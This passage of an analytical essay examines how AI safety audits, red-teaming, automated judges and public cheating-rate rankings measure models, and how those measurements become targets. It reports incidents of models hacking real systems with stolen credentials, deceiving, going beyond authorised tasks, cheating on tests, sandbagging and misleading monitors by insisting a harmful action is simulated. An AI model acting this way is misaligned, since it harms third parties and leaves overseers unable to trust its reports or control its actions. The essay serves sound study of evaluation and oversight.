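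For example, suppose a tool scores each of a model's 2,000 transcripts for misbehaviour, and a typical transcript scores 2 out of 10. If 20 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, they raise the average by only 0.08. If a harmless but erratic model has 200 slightly strange transcripts that each score 4, they raise its average by 0.2, so it looks worse than the model that committed sabotage.

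Bowman avoided this problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts and judging them himself. Scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful, although they did not specifically measure sabotage. The scores can be less accurate when used this way than when averaged into a verdict, because the ranking only has to put a few of the important transcripts near the top.

The contest was harder than a normal audit in one respect, because even the benign models behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

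### Planted faults and natural ones

If an audit method finds a planted fault, we know the method can work. Missing an obvious planted fault would be a strong reason not to trust it. To interpret a clean audit of an ordinary model, we also need to know how closely the planted fault resembles the faults that ordinary training produces.

Suppose an audit examines 1,000 models, of which 50 are overt saboteurs, 50 have a subtler fault and 900 are sound. If it catches 96% of the overt saboteurs and 20% of the models with the subtler fault, and raises no false alarms, then 942 models pass, including 2 overt saboteurs and 40 with the subtler fault. Passing lowers the chance that a model is an overt saboteur from 5% to 0.2%, but the chance that it has the subtler fault only from 5% to 4.2%. An experiment with planted overt saboteurs can estimate the audit's detection rate for overt sabotage, but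 not for the subtler fault.

Treutlein and colleagues say a real saboteur might be harder to catch because it could make its work slightly worse in ways that look like honest mistakes, hide its intentions or behave well whenever it suspects a test. In a separate auditing game, neither reading models' outputs nor simple methods of examining their internal activity could consistently distinguish deliberate underperformance from lack of ability. More varied planted faults should help, and in March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for testing auditing methods, although people chose all of those behaviours too.

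Anthropic's audits have already missed natural faults. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, separate from the one at AISI, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

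Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditors were free to investigate any question, but that had not helped because they had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Even after the incidents, Anthropic's findings depended on where it looked. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access, including the fourth incident. A wider search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A quick scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as severe. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson that Anthropic had found the hacks "because they started looking for them" (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

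The investigators were better at explaining the incidents than the auditors had been at anticipating them, largely because they revised their question. In July, Anthropic had said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed everything was simulated, which is what the models had written in their reasoning. The investigators then tested whether this belief affected what Mythos 5 did. They edited the evidence in the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from various points. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but attacked about as often, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

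They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It could not find a single root cause in training, unlike the teams in the 2025 game, who studied a model in which other researchers had planted one.

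### Red-teaming as a search for counterexamples

*Red-teaming* means searching for inputs or situations in which a system fails. It usually tests a universal claim, such as that no request will get a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. One counterexample refutes the claim, and anyone who doubts the counterexample can repeat the request. This doesn't require a formula for human values, although someone has to judge whether the answer would help a person make a weapon.

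A counterexample proves that a failure exists without showing how common it is. A red team may have spent weeks constructing a situation that no user will ever meet. Rarity hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker will look for the rare input that works. But to assess a model's conduct in ordinary use, a developer also needs to know how often the failure occurs.

Finding no counterexample is much harder to interpret. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that expert red-teamers had spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its *constitutional classifiers*, a system for blocking jailbreaks, without finding a universal jailbreak. If such a jailbreak turned up once in every 1,000 hours of search on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours would be

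e^(−3000/1000) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%

A rate that high is therefore unlikely. But if one jailbreak turned up every 5,000 hours on average, the chance of finding none would be about 55%, and attackers who searched for 50,000 hours could expect to find ten. We would learn almost nothing from finding none in 30 hours. A report that a red team "found no jailbreaks" is of little use unless it includes how long the team searched, how skilled its members were and what access they had.

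Hours are a poor measure of search effort when the searchers improve. Anthropic runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic compared the bounty results for its biological weapons classifiers with those of a new automated system. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. A safeguard that had withstood months of human effort might therefore have failed within two days against the automated system.

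### How an attack success rate becomes a target

People who want to compare models usually turn the search into a number, the *attack success rate*. It is the share of attempted attacks that succeed:

attack success rate = successful attacks / attempted attacks

If 20 of 1,000 red-team attempts succeed, the success rate is 2%, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

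The rate also depends on which attacks the red team included. Adding 1,000 attacks that never work would halve it to 1% without making the model any safer. A developer could get it to zero by training the model to refuse the 20 attacks that had worked, though close variants of them might still work. The original 20 successes would still have been counterexamples, but the new rate of zero would show only that the model resists attacks its developer has already seen, much as a rise in the Texas state scores showed mainly that pupils could do the Texas test.

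A developer who wants to use red-teaming as evidence should have people search again after each repair, without restricting them to the old list of attacks, and should report how much effort it took to find the first serious failure. That figure is harder to improve by adding weak attacks, since searchers who spend time on them are slow to find anything. But a developer could still inflate it by hiring poor searchers.

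It matters whether the target is to find failures or to avoid them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists red-teaming performance as a company goal. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. It declared the goal complete in October. The test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's, which Anthropic judged itself.

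Although Campbell would expect a company to mark its own work generously, Anthropic could have met this goal dishonestly only by inventing holes in its own defences, and a false jailbreak is easy to expose by trying it. A team with a target for *low* attack success can meet it by searching less, which others cannot expose in the same way because there is no jailbreak to try. Rewarding people for the failures they find therefore seems safer than rewarding them for a low failure rate. If the reward depends on the count, though, they may still prefer many trivial failures to one important one.

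### Petri and Bloom

Human auditors can read only a small fraction of what a model writes. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. A person writes a short instruction about what to investigate, an agent builds a situation around it and converses with the model, and the tool scores the transcript for various kinds of behaviour. Bloom, released two months later, generates a set of tests for a behaviour the user chooses, and does not need examples that people have already labelled as right or wrong.

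These tools make it much faster to test for a new behaviour. An auditor who notices that a model exaggerates how much work it has finished can describe the behaviour, generate tests and compare several models under similar conditions, without spending months building a benchmark. This kind of measurement should appeal to anti-formalists because it starts from a description in ordinary language that auditors can easily revise.

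However, once the auditor starts the tool, the description works much like any other metric. The scores depend on how the scoring model interprets "exaggerates", and without labelled examples a mistaken interpretation can go unnoticed. The scores also have no natural scale. Treutlein and colleagues warn that Petri's absolute scores are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary and deliberately hostile mix of prompts. Adding more prompts about sabotage would change the same model's average.

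A model's statements may also mislead an automated judge. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read reasoning traces, on the transcripts of its hacking incidents. The monitors missed the attack by Mythos 5, the worst incident Anthropic assessed in depth, because the model's repeated assertions that everything was simulated led them to conclude that there was no real harm.

Developers have also begun to measure the quality of the audits. Models may recognize an artificial test, so in March 2026 Anthropic introduced the *realism win rate*, which measures how hard it is to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real use. The metric could be a helpful diagnostic, but a team that raised it by trial and error might remove the signs of artificiality it detects and leave others that the audited model can still recognize.

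### Whether experts agree

Audits still depend on someone deciding which oddities matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a related kind of judgement. Experienced safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, and models then had to pick the proposal the experts preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

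Guessing would give 50%, or 46 correct answers. Fable 5 had the best result, with about 55 correct, but with so few pairs the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so that is only about two standard errors above chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

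The figure for humans also needs qualification, because the benchmark covers the cases on which experts agree most. Before the researchers had discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Counting only the judgements they then felt strongly confident about raised agreement to 68%, and selecting pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77%.

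Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's judgement with those of two others who had discussed the same proposals separately, so the increase in agreement does not simply reflect people in the same conversation persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. The experts could still agree and be wrong, since they might all share a mistaken idea of which research is promising.

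Judging a research proposal is harder in some ways than recognizing sabotage in a transcript, so these percentages don't measure how often auditors are wrong. But they suggest that an audit by one person deserves less confidence than its detailed prose might inspire. A developer could have two pairs of auditors read the same transcripts. Each pair would discuss them separately and state how confident it is. The rate at which the pairs agree would be useful evidence about how reliable the auditors are.

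### Reading a model's internal activity

Tools that read a model's internal activity might reduce the need for judgement by showing the model's reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity in words and another to reconstruct it from the description. AI agents given these descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. The agents with descriptions could sometimes succeed without the model's training data, which the losing team in the 2025 game had also lacked.

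The advantage did not appear when researchers studied behaviour that models already had instead of planted faults. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built to test explanations of such behaviour. The idea is that a good explanation should predict what will happen if the circumstances change. For instance, if misleading names in code caused a model to make a programming error, changing the names should prevent the error.

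CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. For each case, an AI agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues then asked other agents to predict the effect of particular edits. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. The agents with tools predicted no better than those without.

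The tools helped in some cases. In the programming error example, one of them showed that the model was treating the task as choosing a number between the two named limits, which pointed to the names as the cause. In other cases, the tools left out the relevant information or misled the agent. They usually described both the prompt feature and the behaviour, which the agent could already see, but almost never showed whether one had caused the other.

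Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games with planted faults, so their result is direct evidence that success on planted faults does not always carry over to natural behaviour. The tools may still be useful in real audits. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, and something like a plan to deceive a grader may be easier to recognize in a model's internal activity than the cause of a coding mistake. But nobody has an equally good way to check those cases, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

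Investigators may soon have to rely more on tools that inspect models' internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools. For now, the strongest investigations combine them with transcripts and with experiments that test how the model responds when the evidence is changed.

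### Whether findings can become targets

A qualitative finding is hard to optimize for because it does not come with a number. To train a model to satisfy an auditor, a developer would need the auditor's verdict on many attempts. Bowman had two hours for five models, and at that rate 1,000 verdicts would take 400 hours.

Automated auditors remove most of this protection, since anyone can turn a written finding into a test and repeat it with little effort. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. It was sensible to test for something the auditors had missed. But the exercise also gave developers a new figure to reduce, and a future model could score 0% by learning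 to recognize that kind of exercise.

Published findings can also enter later models' training data, as descriptions of the blackmail scenarios may have. Researchers found in 2026 that training models on descriptions of how evaluations work can make them score as safer on benchmarks.

People can also shape findings that have no score. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team who said the point of its blackmail experiment was to show policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The results can be accurate and still mislead readers about which risks are most common. Auditors have a reason to look for alarming transcripts if these bring them attention, and to stop looking early if their employer wants to release the model. It is harder to see which transcripts an auditor chose not to open than to check a distorted score against another score.

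Audit findings, then, also become targets, though more slowly than scores do, and good tools are shortening the delay. The ability to ask new questions stays useful for longer, because a developer cannot train a model on a question that nobody has thought of yet, but only if auditors keep using it. People outside the company are in a better position to do so. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information, so it can follow up on questions that did not occur to Anthropic.

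## Whether a measurement can guide decisions without becoming a target

A safety test can guide a company's decision to release a model only if the result could change that decision. But then everyone who wants the model released has a reason to want a better score, even if the company keeps the test secret and never trains on it.

### What a result is worth

In decision theory, the value of a test is how much it improves people's choices. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 5% chance of a serious fault. Releasing a sound model does 10 units of good, releasing a faulty one does 100 units of harm, and holding a model back does no good or harm. Without a test, releasing the model does (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5 units of good on average, so the company releases it.

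Now suppose the company has a test that 60% of faulty models and 2% of sound ones fail, and it holds back any model that fails. It then releases 98% of sound models and 40% of faulty ones, and the average outcome is

(0.95 × 0.98 × 10) − (0.05 × 0.40 × 100) = 7.31

The test is worth the difference, 2.81 units. It is worth nothing to a company that would release the model whatever the result. If staff find ways to get faulty models through the test, so that only 5% of them fail, the average outcome drops to 4.56. The company still acts on the result, but the test is then worth only 0.06 units.

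A measurement can guide decisions without becoming a target, and it can be useful without affecting any decision about what it measures. For example, results from the national NAEP test showed how far to trust Texas's own school test. A developer could likewise use a safety test that carries no consequences to learn when to stop trusting the test it uses to decide releases.

An incentive to raise a score also does little harm if the easiest way to raise it is to do the work better. The Police Foundation's *Police targets* (2021) gives the example of road deaths in the UK. The government set long-term targets in 1987 and 1999 for reducing deaths and serious injuries, and deaths fell from over 5,000 in 1987 to under 2,000 by 2010. Several things contributed to the fall, so the timing doesn't show how much the targets achieved. But deaths are hard to hide, so nobody could have produced a fall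 that large by recording crashes differently.

Safety researchers have few measurements that can guide decisions without becoming targets. The closest may be the number of confirmed incidents in which a model harmed someone outside a test, but a company can lower that number by doing less to find incidents.

### Dials and tin-openers

The pressure on a number also depends on how people respond to it. *How Organisations Measure Success*, by Carter, Day and Klein, studies performance indicators in government departments, public agencies and private businesses. It distinguishes "dials" from "tin-openers". A dial is a precise measure that people can read as performance itself, much as a driver reads a speedometer. A tin-opener only shows that something has changed, and someone then has to investigate. Most indicators are tin-openers, though officials tend to talk about them as dials.

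A consultant writing for the Police Foundation asked a police force for its performance report and received slides of statistics, coloured red and green, with no interpretation. The consultant would have changed the title to "apparent performance" so that readers would ask what was really going on.

When Claude Mythos 5.1's MASK score showed a drop in honesty, Anthropic investigated and traced the drop to the model's handling of system prompts. If a bad score leads only to an investigation, it takes some staff time and perhaps causes the developer some embarrassment, so there is little reason to distort it. There is much more reason if the score can block a release, affect a company's ranking against its competitors, or determine someone's pay or a product's legal status.

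Doctors have had a similar problem. *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement* (Solberg, 1997) distinguishes between measurement for improvement, accountability and research. A clinic that wants to improve needs measurements to choose a problem, record its starting point and check whether a new procedure works. Outsiders holding the clinic accountable want results, such as complication rates or costs, which don't usually show how the clinic got them or what it should change. Research measurements are typically too slow and elaborate to help a single clinic. According to Solberg, the climate of public accountability had made many clinicians uncomfortable with any effort to create measurements, including those they needed to improve care.

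The same could happen in an AI company. Engineers who keep a frank weekly count of a model's lies might stop counting, or define lies more narrowly, if the company published the count or based bonuses on it. The company could use separate tests for improvement and accountability, and let outsiders choose the accountability tests. But outsiders would then miss some of the most informative numbers, and the company could keep bad news private by calling it improvement data. An outside auditor with access to internal records, such as METR has at Anthropic, reduces that risk without turning every count into a public score.

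### What a veto teaches the next attempt

Safety tests clearly influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI shelved the model in late September, a day before its annual developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name.

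NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also mentions the model's progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The good and bad results may be connected, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep its instructions. Averaging the results of all the tests could have hidden the problem.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. As with any screening test, the people preparing the next model can use the failures to learn what to repair, but also how to pass the test.

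Suppose a team has a 50% chance of having repaired a fault, and a repaired model passes the release test 95% of the time. Because the team studied the earlier failures, an unrepaired model now passes the same test 60% of the time, but it would pass a new test for the same fault only 20% of the time. Then:

P(repaired | passes the old test) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30) ≈ 61%

P(repaired | passes a new test) = 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.10) ≈ 83%

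A veto therefore makes the test behind it less reliable for later use. The veto may still be worthwhile, because without it the developer might not have attempted a repair. But the developer should have a new test ready before the repair team looks at the failures, and that team should not see the new test.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and reporting its work. Her statement explains why OpenAI shelved the model, but it doesn't include a score that outsiders could compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's. To judge whether the newer model still has these faults, they would also need to know which tests OpenAI reused, which were new, and whether the standard stayed the same.

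### A public ranking of cheating

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares AI models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* welcomes an independent comparison because most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests. One benchmark records how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole instead of doing its task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

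Gray Swan recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. For example, if an agent encountered 20 a day and had an independent 4.1% chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days. At 0.8%, it would do so on 15% of days.

Publication should do some good. Customers can avoid the worst models, which gives the companies that make them a commercial reason to fix a real fault. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes for a "race to the top". But customers see only the published rate, which is roughly

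published rate = share of runs with cheating × share of that cheating the grader detects

A published cheating rate of 1% could describe a model that cheats in 10% of runs and is caught a tenth of the time, or one that cheats in 1% of runs and is always caught. A developer that trained a model to lower its published rate could end up with either, perhaps without knowing which. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that models may inadvertently learn in training to evade monitors. The tracker's first results are probably its least distorted, because developers finished those models before the ranking existed.

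Small differences near the top may mean little. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4%, about the same as the two Claude models, so one scenario could decide whether a model comes first or fifth. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which used four scenarios, found that the amount of cheating depended heavily on how the prompt was worded.

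The Center for AI Safety's own test, CheatBench, gave different results. Opus 5.5 did best, cheating 11% of the time, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini cheated 75% of the time and Grok 78%. Both tests suggest that Grok and at least some versions of Gemini cheat often, but the tests differ on the rates and on which company's models do best. Timing may explain part of the difference, since CheatBench appeared in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra. The 0.8% figure does not measure the amount of dishonesty in a model.

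The company that does the ranking has incentives too. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training, so some of the companies it ranks are potential customers. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still did worst on a test of *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Its failure rate was 94.3%.

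*Performance indicators* (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005), a report for the Royal Statistical Society on public services, recommends treating indicators as "screening devices" and always publishing their uncertainty. By then, New South Wales and Ireland had legislated against school league tables, and Wales and Northern Ireland had stopped publishing theirs.

Some hospital statisticians prefer control charts to rankings. These charts show whose results fall outside the range that chance would produce, without ranking everyone else. Gray Swan could similarly group models into a few broad bands. The worst models would still stand out, and companies would have less reason to compete over a fraction of a percentage point, except near the edge of a band.

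### Pay and legal status

The pressure to game a measurement is usually greatest when the result decides someone's income or whether a company may sell its product. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco write in Issues in Science and Technology that an AI model could learn to detect a test and change its behavior without anyone instructing it to.

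The European Union's AI Act sets different legal duties for different categories of system, so a developer gains if its product falls into a category with lighter duties. For high-risk systems, companies can't satisfy the Act just by passing a test before release, because they must also report serious incidents and monitor their products after sale. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, which should make it harder for developers to prepare for particular questions.

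The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on monitoring deployed systems in March 2026. According to Gasser and colleagues' summary, evaluations before release have become increasingly sophisticated, but monitoring after release remains underdeveloped and lacks settled methods or even common terms. Monitoring matters for the dilemma because it can show whether a test predicted what models do in real use. NIST has also advised evaluators to look for loopholes in their own tasks, since models may have learned to exploit such loopholes during training.

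### Reviewing tests and retiring them

Gasser and colleagues want regulators and auditors to examine their own tests as carefully as they examine AI systems. They compare current oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred images in 1990. Its mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns, but it had passed inspection because the testing instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check.

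They first propose specifying how people will make a decision, who will take part and what will count as evidence of harm, instead of setting a numerical target. The participants could then change the categories when they no longer fit. For instance, if a lender's credit-scoring system passes a fairness audit, reviewers might ask whether it has begun to use postcodes or shopping habits as substitutes for the characteristics the audit checks.

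They also recommend using several measures and keeping them separate. A company that uses AI to choose job applicants could check how well the system picks suitable people, whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on applicants from other settings. NIST's report similarly divides monitoring into six categories, including security, human factors and large-scale impacts. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Performance, not theatre* gives much the same advice to public services, using the example of ambulance response times, which are easier to measure than how patients fare.

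Separate measures can expose an easy way of gaming one of them, but publishing them all is not enough if only one determines the ranking. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025) pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for risk and the worst possible score for refusing harmless requests. But Scale AI ranks the models by risk and puts the refusal score in brackets, so this useless model would still come first.

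The remaining proposals concern *metric decay*, in which a test becomes less informative as developers adapt to it. Every major evaluation framework would have an expiry date, after which its results would count only if someone had shown that it still worked. Evaluators would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and gains that do not appear in real use. They would then look for a replacement and also ask why they had trusted the old test.

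Most of these signs are ambiguous. Scores may bunch near the maximum because developers have learned the test or because models have improved, and evaluators can often tell which only from what happens after release. Gasser and colleagues also regard decay as inevitable under enough pressure, but the rankings on popular image tests survived years of reuse. An expiry date is therefore best treated as a deadline for checking a test, because replacing tests on a fixed schedule would discard some good ones.

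### The case for a fixed line

People who review their own categories can also revise them for bad reasons. A company that dislikes a result in the week before a launch might sincerely conclude that the test had become outdated. Publishing a threshold before running the test would make that harder, because outsiders could compare the result with the threshold. It would also answer thezvi's complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what result would have changed its decisions. Bird and colleagues likewise want definitions to stay the same over time, with a documented reason for any exception.

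A release threshold has to specify the number of runs and attempts allowed, as well as the score. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that cheats in more than 20 of 1,000 runs. A model with a true cheating rate of 2.3% has about a 30% chance of passing by luck. If the company can repeat the test up to two more times if the model fails, the chance of passing rises to about two in three.

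Fixed thresholds have other weaknesses. A developer has little reason to improve a model that passes, even if it cheats in 19 runs, and no threshold covers a fault nobody has thought of. Adding thresholds also makes false alarms more likely. If a sound model has an independent 2% chance of failing each of ten tests, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least one.

Reviews and fixed thresholds are compatible if people decide in advance how a threshold may change. Gasser and colleagues cite US guidance that requires companies making medical devices that use AI to submit a plan for how they will modify a system and validate the changes. Bird and colleagues recommend a written protocol that records the reasoning behind each indicator, along with independent scrutineers who check for inappropriate changes to targets and report publicly.

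When a developer replaces a test, it should run the new one on the old model too. Suppose the old model cheated 4% of the time on the old test and its successor cheats 6% of the time on the new one. The successor looks worse, but if the old model cheats 9% of the time on the new test, the successor is probably better.

The threshold could also apply in only one direction. A failure would block the release whatever the reviewers thought, while a pass would leave the decision to reviewers who had investigated the model and read its transcripts. This suits tests in which a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, and it doesn't require anyone to define what makes a model safe. It also makes gaming the test less rewarding, because reviewers would still ask a faulty model that passed questions its developers could not fully anticipate.

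Such a rule would sometimes delay a sound model, perhaps because the model had misinterpreted an artificial test. A company might reasonably want to overrule the result in those cases. It could require a published explanation and an outside reviewer's agreement for each exception, and outsiders could then count the exceptions.
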